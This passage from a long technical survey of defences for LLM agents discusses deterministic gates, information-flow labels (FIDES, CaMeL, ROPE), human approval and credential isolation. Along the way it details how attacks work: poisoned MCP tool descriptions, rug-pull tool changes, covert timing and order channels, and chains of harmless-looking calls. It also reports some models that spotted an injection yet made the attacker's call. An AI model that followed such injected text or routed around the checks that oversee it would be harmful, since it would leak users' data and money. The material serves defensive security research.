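Some attacks don't require any tool call. One of the attack goals in AgentDojo is only to make the agent output a certain sentence, and it accounted for 36 percent of the successful attacks against Sapien. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL's designers list misleading text as a non-goal.

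A false answer can also lead to a harmful payment later. If the assistant tells the user that the plumber's new account number is genuine, the user may add it to the approved list. R1 will then allow payments to the attacker.

An attacker may instead want the agent to stop working. An email could convince the assistant that somebody has already paid this week's bills, and the assistant would then make no payment call for the gate to refuse. Tiffany and colleagues say that Sapien does not aim to prevent this, since no gate can make an agent act.

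The attacker can also use the rules to block legitimate work. If a hijacked assistant pays the plumber 500 euros in the morning for no reason, R2 will block payment of the plumber's real bill that afternoon. A separate program could at least alert the user to overdue invoices.

### Leaks through timing and order

A permitted call can also convey a secret through its timing or its position among other calls. Butler Lampson described the underlying problem in 1973 as the confinement problem. A customer gives confidential data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that none of it reaches the program's owner. Blocking the program's ordinary messages isn't enough, because the program can also signal through covert channels, which include anything that it can affect and the owner can observe. Lampson suspected that removing every covert channel would often be impossible, according to *A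 Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026), which extends his analysis to AI agents. Where a channel can't be removed, he suggested reducing how much information it can carry.

Suppose the gate lets the assistant fetch ten fixed pages from one website, in any order. Because the addresses are fixed, the assistant can't put mailbox text in them. But the website's owner can see the order of the requests, and there are

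10! = 3,628,800

possible orders. That is more than enough to convey a six-digit security code, which has only a million possible values. If the gate required a fixed order, the order would convey nothing, but the delays between requests still could. Sapien can enforce a fixed order, but its policies often leave the order open so that the agent can work flexibly. Tiffany and colleagues exclude leaks through timing and order from its protection.

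Refusals can carry information too. If the gate refuses a 100-euro transfer to the plumber under R2, the agent learns that the plumber has already received more than 400 euros that day. It can then hint at this in a permitted email. *Causality Laundering* (2026) proposes a monitor that records a link between each refusal and what the agent does next, and checks whether that link leads to a call that could send data out. The monitor can't detect whether the refusal influenced the model, so as a precaution it has to assume that the refusal did.

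### Using a model as judge

A model judge can consider meaning, so it might detect that an email contains a suspicious link or that a summary is false. Fooling Sapien's judge doesn't override the fixed rules, but the judge can block legitimate work. In one AgentDojo task, it blocked the agent from updating the rent because the user had called it a "standing order" and the database listed it as a one-time payment.

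A judge also needs the right information. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives two examples in which Claude Code's auto mode allowed a user-requested command that had harmful side effects. A deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and a database update also deleted three tables. The paper's system gives its model judge a short report of what the command changes, and with this report the judge blocked both commands. The agent then completed both tasks safely another way. A typical decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

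A judge wouldn't detect the plumber's inflated invoice from a report of effects, because the payment does what it appears to do. The judge would need the 180-euro quote for comparison.

### Asking a person to approve

The user may remember the quote, so asking them to approve each payment could stop the inflated invoice. But people who receive many requests tend to examine each one less carefully, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93 percent of permission prompts. It also added a sandbox that let the agent do more without asking, which cut the number of prompts by 84 percent.

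Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how often people approve actions that nobody requested. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. One group of 34, who had to approve or deny every action, allowed 94.1 percent of the required actions but also 40.3 percent of the unrequested ones.

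People distinguished between the unrequested actions. In this group, 88.2 percent allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 20.6 percent let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Many may have welcomed the airport call, but they also approved 32 percent of the other unrequested actions, including 12 of 34 requests to permanently delete an old timesheet. Fatigue probably doesn't explain many of these approvals, because participants made only 18 decisions in a session of about 11 minutes.

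Another group of 35 participants first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked about unrequested actions, they approved 66.8 percent of them. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the group that decided on each action individually. Yan recruited some of the rules group later, so the comparison wasn't fully randomised, and no participant had real money or data at risk.

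Even expert, attentive supervisors may miss defects in an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks, and some of its work contained defects that produced no visible error. Participants who missed these defects often felt highly confident. Their checks were too general to reveal the defects.

Approval prompts often leave out what a person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command that ran a script but not what the script would do. Some reports involved both. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only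 the raw command. The prompt "Pay the plumber 480 euros? The quote was 180" would give the user a much better chance of noticing the false invoice than "Allow transfer?"

Designers can also ask less often, for example only for large payments or after the agent has read untrusted material. Asking only after the agent has read untrusted material reduced the remaining harm in the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, though the reviewer was simulated too. Letting the system learn from past approvals is riskier. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadline pressure, so a system shouldn't treat it as permission to stop asking.

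### Narrower tools

A designer can also limit the agent's choices. Tiffany and colleagues point out that a gate can easily check `send_money(recipient, amount)`, because the arguments show what the call will do, but not `run_python(source)`, because the source could be almost any program. In their Toolathlon tests, they removed the general Python tool and made each policy specify which terminal commands the agent could run. Sapien's results might have been worse without these restrictions.

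The assistant's designer could replace `transfer(to, amount)` with `pay_job(job)`, which pays the amount the user accepted when ordering the repair. The inflated invoice would then have no effect, because neither the plumber's email nor the model would determine the amount. But the user would have to record each quote, and an attacker who could change those records could still change the payment.

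The designer could also replace `send_email(to, body)` with `confirm_visit(to, day)`, which inserts one of five weekdays into a fixed message. The assistant could then no longer send harmful links or invent news about the user moving out. A hijacked assistant could still confirm a day when nobody would be at home, or leak a secret through its choice of day, though at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, per message. The change would also prevent the assistant from answering the plumber's questions about the repair.

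## What if several tools or agents combine to cause harm?

Suppose the user's mailbox contains a letter from a clinic. A hijacked assistant can read the letter with `read_inbox` and then email its contents to the landlord. The gate allows both calls, because no rule restricts reading and the landlord is on the approved list. A designer who reviewed each tool separately could easily overlook this combination.

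Tools can combine to cause harm in three ways. A gate that checks only tool calls gets different information in each case.

| How the tools combine | Example | What the gate sees |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted calls do harm in sequence | The assistant reads the clinic's letter and emails it to the landlord | Both calls, but not where the email's text came from |
| One tool steers the use of another | A weather tool's description contains an instruction to email the letter to the landlord | The email, but not the instruction behind it |
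| Two tools cooperate by design | A calendar tool returns a "reference number" that encodes a clinic appointment, and the model passes it to a weather tool from the same supplier | Two ordinary calls and a meaningless number |

A supplier whose calendar tool runs in a sandbox without internet access could use the coded number to get data out, because the model would carry it outside the sandbox. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) warns that attackers can publish useful-looking tools that contain hidden malicious code, and that one tool's output can become another tool's arguments without being checked.

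Blocking all outgoing email once the assistant has opened the mailbox would stop most legitimate replies. A less disruptive defence needs more information, such as what the tool descriptions contain or where the text of an email came from.

### How tool descriptions reach the model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for connecting tools to agents. A program called a server offers one or more tools. When the agent's software connects to a server, it requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema for its arguments. The software puts all this into the model's input so that the model can choose which tool to use.

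Anyone who writes a tool description can get text into the model's input, even if the agent never uses that tool. The text arrives before the model requests any call, so a gate on calls hasn't yet had anything to check. For example, the description of a weather tool could include a claim that company policy requires the agent to copy private files to an outside address. The model could then do so with legitimate file and web tools.

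*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) examined the code of 11 frameworks, or software libraries for building agents. All 11 passed tool descriptions to the model without checking them for instructions. A description can also influence which tool the model picks. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, gives the example of a description containing an instruction to always choose that tool first.

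### How often poisoned descriptions work

Shaikh and Montaruli connected each agent to two servers, one with five ordinary tools for handling files and exchanging data over the web, and the other with tools whose definitions were poisoned. They planted a secret in the agent's files and set up a web server to record anything the agent sent there. In July 2026 they tested 45 attacks on 18 models, using the 11 frameworks and OpenAI's API without a framework.

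Attacks succeeded in 22.9 percent of the runs that produced a verdict. The rate ranged from 0.4 percent for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 percent for Amazon Nova Pro. It also varied by class of attack:

| Class of attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Steering the arguments of a call | 51.9% |
| Instructions in a tool's description | 27.2% |
| Confused deputy | 25.7% |
| Poisoned memory | 11.5% |
| False claims of authority | 3.3% |
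| Text hidden in special characters | 0.0% |

In these figures, a run counts as a success if the agent made a call that served the attack, even if no secret got out. Of the 2,113 successes, 742 reached the researchers' web server, and 255 of those delivered the planted secret. In another 1,067, the agent put the attacker's web address into a call to a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call but sent nothing on. A real attacker would have received whatever the agent put into that call. A gate should therefore treat a tool's supplier as a recipient of every argument passed to the tool, whatever address the arguments name.

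The choice of framework usually made little difference. Nine of the 12 configurations had attack success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent. One exception was Pydantic AI, at 16.6 percent, because it rejects a tool with the same name as an existing one. The developers hadn't intended this as a defence against poisoned descriptions, but it is a simple deterministic check that other frameworks could copy.

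In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the call the attacker wanted anyway. A rule like R1 for web requests would have refused a call to the researchers' server in all these cases, because the address wasn't approved. But it wouldn't stop a poisoned description that steers the agent towards an approved recipient.

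### Descriptions that change after approval

One precaution is to scan descriptions before the model reads them. Shaikh and Montaruli tried this with a scanner that looks for fixed text patterns. It rejected 20 of the 45 attacks, so an attacker could still use any of the other 25. It also rejected 7.2 percent of 125 harmless descriptions.

A supplier can also offer a harmless tool, wait for the user to approve it, and then change it. *ETDI* (2025) calls this a "rug pull" and says that MCP clients typically don't recheck an approved tool's full definition before each use. If the name stays the same, the user may never get a new approval request. Shaikh and Montaruli don't report a separate rate for this attack, but none of the frameworks they audited compares a tool's new description with the old one.

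A gate can make this comparison by storing a hash, a short fingerprint of the tool's definition, when the user approves it. It then refuses the tool if

hash(current definition) ≠ hash(approved definition).

The refusal lasts until somebody reviews the new version. This check is deterministic and catches any change to the description or the schema, including changes that a scanner would classify as harmless. But the supplier can change the code on the server without changing the definition, and the hash would then stay the same.

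### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project that was in public preview in April 2026, places checks at three points. Before the model sees a tool definition, the toolkit scans it for hidden instructions and for names that imitate other tools. Before each call, it applies fixed rules that allow the call, deny it, or require approval. After the call, it inspects the tool's response before the agent reads it. The toolkit also logs every attempted call and decision.

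For the assistant, the scan might catch the poisoned weather description. If it didn't, R1 would still block an email to a stranger, and response inspection might catch an injection in a web page. The scan and the inspection depend on recognising bad text, so they can't offer the same guarantee as R1.

Microsoft lists tool poisoning among the risks that the toolkit fully covers. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner is a different program, but the 25 attacks it missed are a reason to be cautious about such claims. In Microsoft's internal test, agents that had only safety instructions in the prompt broke the policy in 26.67 percent of adversarial cases. This result supports adding checks outside the model but doesn't measure how well the toolkit's checks work.

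Microsoft also says the toolkit did not yet connect calls that are each allowed but together form an attack. It therefore wouldn't link the call that read the clinic's letter to the later call that sent the email.

### Chains of harmless-looking calls

In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) studied how well such chains work. In one of their examples, an attacker asks an agent to compress an important document into an archive, then to delete the original because the archive contains a copy, and finally to free up space by deleting all archives. Each request sounds routine, but together they destroy every copy of the document.

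The attacker here is the person typing the requests, such as someone who has taken over the user's account. For each of 483 cases, one model planned a chain of two to six calls and another ran it in a test environment to make sure it worked. The researchers then wrote every call except the last into the conversation history, as if the agent had already made them. An attacking model had three turns to get the agent to make the final, harmful call.

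The attacks succeeded in an average of 91.2 percent of cases across eight agents, all using models from 2025 or earlier. The fabricated history was only part of the reason, since in 390 of the cases a direct request for the final step succeeded 72.8 percent of the time, compared with 95.1 percent for the full attack. The attacks succeeded less often when the attacker knew less. With real file and browser tools connected through MCP, an attacker who couldn't inspect the environment in advance succeeded in 35.5 percent of cases against GPT-4.1, compared with 12.5 percent without a prepared chain.

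Asking the model to consider the whole conversation before each call helped only briefly. The instruction cut the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 from 87.4 to 58.6 percent on the attacker's first turn, but the rate was back up to 86.7 percent by the third.

Li and colleagues didn't test a gate. A gate that recorded which archives held the last copy of a document could block the final deletion however the attacker worded the request. But somebody would have to think of that rule in advance, and the gate would need data on what each archive contained.

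An outside attacker can also lead an agent through several steps. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of long attacks, a web page sends the agent to the inbox, a planted message there sends it to another page, and that page gets it to change a Slack workspace's membership.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A designer can't anticipate every harmful chain but can remove a capability that a whole class of chains requires. For an outsider to steal the clinic's letter, the assistant must be able to access private data, read text that outsiders can write, and send data out. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

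Meta's "Rule of Two", published the same year, limits an agent to two of these properties in one session unless a person supervises it. Meta's version of the third property also includes changing things, so `transfer` would count as well as `send_email`. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes similar guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

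The assistant has all three properties. Removing `send_email` and `transfer` wouldn't be enough, because `fetch_page` can also leak private text. Removing all three tools would make the letter much less dangerous, but the assistant could no longer answer mail or pay bills.

The designer could instead split the work between two agents. One would read the mailbox and have no outgoing tools, and the other would send messages and have no access to the mailbox. But if the sending agent uses summaries written by the reading agent, the pair has all three properties again, so the rule must apply to every group of agents that share data.

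### Following the clinic's letter with labels

Information-flow control restricts where particular data may go without taking away the agent's tools. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to each piece of data, one listing who may read it and the other recording whether it is trusted.

In the mailbox, a natural choice is to let the sender and the recipients of each message read it. The clinic's letter then has the readers {user, clinic}, and a message from the landlord has {user, landlord}. If the assistant writes a text z using both x and y, only people who may read both sources may read the result:

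readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

A text that draws on both messages therefore has only the user as a permitted reader. When the assistant requests `send_email(to, body)`, the gate checks whether

to ∈ readers(body).

The landlord isn't in {user}, so the gate refuses the email.

In this simple form, the check would refuse far too much. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used, so the system has to assume that it used everything. Once the model has read both messages, even the reply "Tuesday is fine" has only the user as a permitted reader. FIDES avoids this by keeping data out of the main model's input:

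1. The assistant calls `read_inbox`. The software stores the text of the clinic's letter as `mail_1` and the landlord's message as `mail_2`. The main model sees only these names, not the text.
2. The main model asks a second, isolated model to draft a reply to `mail_2`. The isolated model has no tools and can't read `mail_1`.
3. The software stores the draft as `reply_1`, with the readers {user, landlord}.
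4. The main model requests `send_email(landlord, reply_1)`. The gate finds the landlord among the permitted readers and allows the call.

An injection in the landlord's message could spoil the draft but couldn't add anything from the clinic's letter. If the main model tried to send `mail_1` to the landlord, the gate would block it.

The trust label protects against unwanted actions. FIDES marks the user's request as trusted and text from outsiders as untrusted, and it treats anything derived from both as untrusted. A policy can allow a payment only if the decision to make it is based entirely on trusted data. If the main model opens an untrusted email to decide what to do next, its later decisions become untrusted, and the gate refuses the payment or passes it to a person.

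When the main model needs only a small piece of information, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, the isolated model can return just "yes" or "no". An attacker could still make the answer wrong, but couldn't put an instruction in it.

FIDES controls the data that calls contain, but not what outsiders can infer from which calls the agent makes or in what order. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because preventing such inferences would essentially require forbidding all outgoing calls after the agent has read anything secret.

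### What CaMeL and FIDES cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that agents completed without any attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Label checks, nothing hidden from the model | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

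Hiding data recovered some of the lost work in all but the travel tasks. GPT-4o often confused the names of the stored data, and switching to o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41 to 68 percent. Many of the other failures were intentional, such as those on banking tasks that required the agent to follow instructions in a file.

FIDES reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 without a defence to zero. The benchmark counted three successes with FIDES, but the researchers inspected and rejected them. They excluded some kinds of cases because the policy permitted the action, such as sending a Slack message without a link, so the zero means that no attack broke the policy.

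CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates instructions from data more strictly. A model turns the user's request into a program before it reads any outside data. Ordinary code then runs the program, tracks the source of each value, and checks each call. Its designers report that it solved 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. The gap was larger in Sharma and colleagues' test with Claude Sonnet 5.

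A program written in advance can't adapt to what the agent learns, so CaMeL can't handle a request like "do what the landlord asks". Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found in *ROPE* that CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, where agents often have to change their plans. Kim and colleagues write that existing methods of this kind slow agents considerably.

Completion rates may make label checks look worse than they are. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that an undefended agent would usually need a person to approve each consequential action. They measured the share of all AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed without any approvals. With o3-mini, an agent without labels completed 24.3 percent and FIDES completed 50.1 percent. Their own system, Prudentia, completed 59.1 percent by telling the main model about the labels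 and rules so that it could account for them when planning.

Prudentia also lets the user declare a whole message trusted. If an email lists ten errands, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten calls. But any injection in the email then becomes trusted too, so the user has to read it carefully. The experiments didn't test whether people would, because they assumed that a person would always make the right decision.

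### ROPE checks values at the outgoing call

ROPE lets the main model read everything and checks only the values in its tool calls. Before the task starts, a separate model reads the user's request and other trusted information, and chooses a rule for each sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment. The rule specifies whether the value must appear in the user's request, in a message from an authenticated sender whom the user named, or in a protected part of the user's own records. Ordinary code then checks each call against these rules.

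Suppose the user says, "Pay the plumber's invoice. His account number is in his email." If the assistant proposes an account number from an email that the plumber really sent, the gate allows it. If the number appears only in an email from a stranger posing as the plumber, the gate blocks it. Rewording the fake email makes no difference, because the gate checks only the value and the authenticated sender.

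Ma and colleagues tested the defence ROPE with four models on AgentDyn, and at most 0.3 percent of attacks succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6 to 0.3 percent, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 46.7 to 36.7 percent. With Progent, completion was only 6.7 percent in the same test. Ma and colleagues also tested long attacks from AgentLAB that spread an injection over several steps. Between 28.7 and 71.0 percent of these succeeded without a defence, depending on the model, and none succeeded with ROPE.

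However, ROPE offers little protection for the clinic's letter, because it usually leaves the text of a message unrestricted. If the user had asked for an email to the landlord, a hijacked assistant could include the letter in it. Across all their tests with standard injections, Ma and colleagues found 51 successful attacks. In 21 of them, the agent sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a permitted recipient. Another 23 only changed the agent's reply to the user. In the remaining seven, the user had told the agent to take a sensitive value from text that the attacker could edit.

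The same checks can block legitimate work. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, but the supplier's account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have altered, so ROPE refused the payment. This kind of problem accounted for 83 of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had refused a call.

The results also depend on which model writes the rules. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote them, 0.3 percent of attacks against GPT-4o-mini succeeded, compared with 5.8 percent when Gemini 3 Flash did. Forbidding the rule-writing model to loosen the default rules reduced the attack success rate to zero, but with the cheaper rule-writing models, the agent then completed only 15.0 to 18.3 percent of ordinary tasks.

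### Missing and mistaken labels

FIDES and ROPE can only be as reliable as their labels. In the FIDES tests, the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so every attack had the right label. In a real mailbox, nobody knows in advance which messages an attacker will use. If a trusted colleague forwards a malicious message and the system labels it by the colleague's address, the system will treat the message as trusted.

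Both systems also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so they don't address poisoned ones. A poisoned description would reach FIDES's main model as trusted text, and decisions based on it would pass the trust check. An agent that uses tools from outside suppliers needs a separate check on those tools' definitions.

Some systems use a language model to find private data that has lost its label. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives an example in which a model compares a person's medical records with a message the agent is about to send. The comparison might detect a reworded diagnosis, but its errors are subject to the trade-off Ray describes.

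Labels can also disappear when the agent stores data. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saves a confidential financial forecast in its memory. Three days later, in a new session, it retrieves the forecast and puts it in a report. If the system saved the text without its label, the gate can't detect that the report contains confidential data.

Cai and colleagues built an auditing tool, NeuroTaint, that traces such connections through logs. On their own benchmark of 400 scenarios, it found 93.5 percent of the flows from untrusted sources to sensitive calls, and 92.1 percent of its findings were correct. Its combined score was 0.928 out of 1, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. FIDES missed a case in which a poisoned search result changed which tool the agent called. This is surprising because Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to treat a decision made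 after reading untrusted text as untrusted. The version that Cai's team tested may therefore not represent the full system. NeuroTaint works only after the agent has finished, so it can't prevent the leaks it finds.

### When the gates need a shared record

If the user runs two assistants, each with its own gate and its own record of payments, both can pay the plumber 500 euros on the same day. Each gate applies R2 correctly to its own assistant, but the plumber receives 1,000 euros. To enforce the limit across both assistants, the gates must share one total and update it one call at a time.

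Labels also have to follow data from one agent to another. Suppose the reading agent copies the clinic's letter into a shared notes file, and the sending agent later emails the file to the landlord. The sending agent's gate can block the email only if the file carries the letter's label. The agents could use a shared record of labels, or the storage system could keep each label with its file. Labels also have to persist when a single agent saves data in one session and retrieves it in another.

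A shared record is less useful against tools or agents that cooperate by design. It would show that the calendar tool's reference number went to the weather tool, and a strict rule could block all data passing from one to the other. If the gates allowed the number through, the record wouldn't show what the number meant. Two agents could also signal to each other through the timing of permitted calls, which data labels don't cover.

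Detecting a changed tool description doesn't require a shared record, because any single gate can do it by comparing hashes. Sharing records also doesn't correct a mistaken label or expose a tool that gives false reports. If the payment tool reports a transfer of 180 euros but sends 480, every gate will record 180. The user could discover the difference by comparing the record with a statement obtained directly from the bank, but only after the money had gone.

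## Which actions never reach the gate?

A gate's guarantee covers only its checked interface, the set of calls that pass through it. The guarantee is that history(M, x) always stays within P, where history(M, x) contains only the actions the gate lets through. If the assistant can make payments another way, those payments aren't part of history(M, x), and the guarantee can hold while an attacker empties the account.

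An unchecked route also makes the gate's later decisions unreliable. If the assistant pays the plumber 400 euros through that route, the gate's record shows that the plumber has received nothing today, so the gate will allow another 500 euros, for a total of 900.

Write E for the set of actions through which the agent can affect anything outside itself, and C for the checked interface. Complete mediation, the requirement that every such action passes through the check, is then

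E ⊆ C.

A designer can read C from the gate's configuration. E is harder to list because it depends on every program, key and network connection the agent can reach. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, examined 11 real attacks on agent products. It classifies three of them as violating complete mediation and all 11 as violating secure information flow.

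### Where the gaps are

| Gap | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Built-in tools | The agent software comes with its own web and file tools, and nobody has connected them to the gate |
| Credentials that work elsewhere | The bank's access key is in a file on the agent's machine, where any program can use it |
| General-purpose tools | One permitted call runs a program that makes several payments |
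| A gate in the agent's own process | Code running in that process can change the approved list |
| Changes between check and effect | The user revokes access after the gate has allowed a transfer but before the bank carries it out |

A model can bypass the gate without trying to evade it if it has two tools for the same job and the gate checks only one. Kodathala (2026), in *AIAUTHZ*, tested an external gateway with two agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent's loop. When a runtime's own command-line, file and web tools were left on, the model used them for the sensitive action and never consulted the gateway. Kodathala doesn't say how often this happened, but a designer needs to account for it even if it is rare.

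Checking a tool's name may not be enough either. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that a malicious add-on may be able to replace the program behind a trusted tool's name. The gate would then approve a call to a trusted payment tool, for example, but a different program would run.

A gate that shares a process with the agent may still be secure if all the tools are narrow. A language model produces only text, so it can't alter the gate's memory unless a tool lets it. But a tool that runs arbitrary code in that process could rewrite the approved list or skip the check, which is why Agenra's protection doesn't extend to arbitrary Python code.

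### One permitted call, many actions

The arguments of `send_money(recipient, amount)` show what the call will do, but the only argument of `run_python(source)` is the text of a program. That program might add up this week's bills, or it might make a hundred payments in a loop. The gate would count one call in either case, so its record of payments would be wrong if the program made the hundred payments.

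A gate that reads a program's source can still miss actions the program will take. Programmers can write the same action in endlessly many ways, so a rule that looks for particular words will miss some of them. No method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever make a payment. The program's effect may also depend on a file or web page that changes after the gate has checked the call.

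People write policies about payments, recipients and private data, but an agent acts through shells (programs that run typed commands), interpreters and web services. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this mismatch a semantic gap. In older systems, different layers enforce different rules. The operating system controls which files a browser may write, and the browser controls which website receives which cookie. An agent turns a request in ordinary language straight into low-level commands, with no layer in between that could check a rule about payments.

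A list of approved commands narrows the gap, but its author has to understand everything each command can do. In one of the 11 attacks, Claude Code required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but its developers had mistakenly exempted one, which the attack used to send secrets from a developer's machine.

The assistant's designer could remove `run_python`. If the assistant needs to write programs, the designer could run them in a sandbox with no bank key or internet connection, where they can pay only by requesting `transfer` from the gate. A program with a hundred payments would then make a hundred separate calls, and the gate would block further payments once the limit was reached. IronClaw, an open-source agent built with security in mind, similarly runs the tools it calls directly in a restricted environment, where they can read only a workspace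 folder and contact only approved web addresses.

### Keeping the keys away from the agent

A bank accepts any well-formed request that carries a valid key, whether or not a gate approved it. If only the gate holds the key, an agent that bypasses the gate can still contact the bank but can't log in.

Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, does this with a credential broker. The agent refers to each secret by a placeholder name, and the gateway inserts the real key after authorising the call. The gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, so a hijacked agent can't edit the policy. The gateway also requires a cryptographic signature on every user message and gives each tool call the rights of whoever sent the latest verified message, so a stranger in a shared chat can't gain the owner's rights by claiming to be the owner. The signature doesn't help if an email in the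 owner's session contains injected instructions, because the calls they trigger carry the owner's rights.

By default, aiAuthZ only returns a decision and relies on the runtime to enforce it. In an optional mode, the gateway makes the call itself. The broker needs this mode because the agent never receives the key. A designer who keeps the default gets the separate policy but not this stronger protection.

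Kodathala proposes two further measures against built-in tools. The first is a program that checks the configuration files of common runtimes and raises an error if their own tools overlap with the gateway's. The second puts the agent on an internal network where the gateway is the only way out, and blocks its access to the host machine's files. Kodathala ranks the credential broker as the strongest of the three, but the broker protects only services that require a key. Any program can request a public web page without a key, so the network restriction is still necessary to stop the agent from leaking text in a web address.

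The gateway performed well in tests, but the tests provide little evidence about bypasses. Kodathala ran 15 models through eight attack scenarios, five times each, and counted a scenario as an attempt if the model made the dangerous call in any run. Fourteen models completed all eight scenarios and refused between 38 and 100 percent of them. With the gateway, no dangerous call got through for any of the 15. The policy reserved the necessary tools for the owner, and the person making the requests wasn't the owner, so the gateway's refusals followed directly from the rules. The result also shows, as Kodathala points out, that the outcome was the same whichever model made the call.

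On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kodathala tried 20 combinations of user task and injection per condition with Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The gateway blocked all seven calls the models made for the attacker, but no attack had succeeded without the gateway either. The gateway also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 100 to 80 percent with both models. Kodathala attributes the blocking to a list of known payees, much like R1, and says any gate with the same list would have blocked the same calls. No experiment compared the separate machine with a gate inside the agent's process, so its extra security is supported by argument but has not been measured.

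Moving the gate makes the trusted base less exposed to the agent, but not smaller. The base now includes the gateway machine, its encryption key, the users' signing keys and, if several copies of the gateway run at once, their shared record of used messages. Anyone who takes over the gateway machine defeats the design. The assistant's designer must also make sure that no second credential exists, such as a logged-in bank session in a browser on the agent's machine.

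### Permits for one exact action

A designer can also make the tool refuse any call that lacks proof of approval. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a system of this kind that his company develops. It works as follows:

1. Faramesh converts the proposed call to a standard form, so that the order of the arguments, for example, makes no difference.
2. It computes a hash of that form.
3. It decides whether the policy allows the call in the current state.
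4. If so, it signs a permit that contains the hash, the version of the policy and a fingerprint of the state.
5. The executor, the program that carries out the call, checks the signature and runs the call only if its hash matches the permit.

A permit to pay the plumber 180 euros can't be used to pay him 480 or to pay someone else. It also expires, and it becomes invalid if the policy changes.

Fatmi tested Faramesh on a single computer against 10,000 direct calls without a permit, 10,000 calls through a different client program, and 10,000 attempts to reuse a permit for another action. None succeeded. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds.

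Another of Fatmi's results is hard to reconcile with those zeros. He defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that ran without a valid permit, and reports coverage of 99.87 percent with deliberate bypass attempts and 99.93 percent without them. Taken literally, about seven in every 10,000 attempts ran without a valid permit even when nobody tried to bypass the system. Fatmi attributes the gap in normal operation to malformed requests and faults that the test introduced on purpose. But if a fault lets an action run without a permit, the protection has failed. The figures therefore don't support his description of the boundary as non-bypassable.

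The executors in these tests were also built to demand permits, but the user's bank does not check Faramesh permits. Somebody would have to place an executor in front of the bank and give it the only copy of the bank key. Permits therefore depend on exclusive credentials, just as aiAuthZ's broker does. The trusted base must also include the signing key, every executor and the code that produces the standard form. If that code dropped an important detail, such as the currency, two payments that differed only in that detail would share one permit.

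### Joining the check to the effect

Even a valid permit can be out of date by the time the tool uses it. Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, gives the example of an agent that pays from a shared account. The policy check finds enough money and allows the transfer. Another transaction then lowers the balance, and the transfer goes ahead although it no longer meets the rule. If s is the state at the check, s* the state when the action a runs, and Adm(s, a) means that the rules permit a in state s, the failure is

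Adm(s, a) = true, but Adm(s*, a) = false.

Fernandez proves that a system that checks an action in one step and executes it in another can't guarantee that the action is still allowed when it executes. The proof assumes that the rule depends on state that can change, and that outside events can change it between the two steps without the gate being able to delay them. A more sophisticated policy doesn't help, because the check can't use information about a change that hasn't happened yet. The theorem doesn't apply if nothing can change the relevant state between the steps.

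In the assistant's case, R2 depends on the gate's own record of payments. The gate can lock the record, reserve 180 euros in it before the transfer, and make any other call wait. A rule such as "leave at least 1,000 euros in the account" depends on the bank balance, which the gate can't lock and which also changes when the user pays by card.

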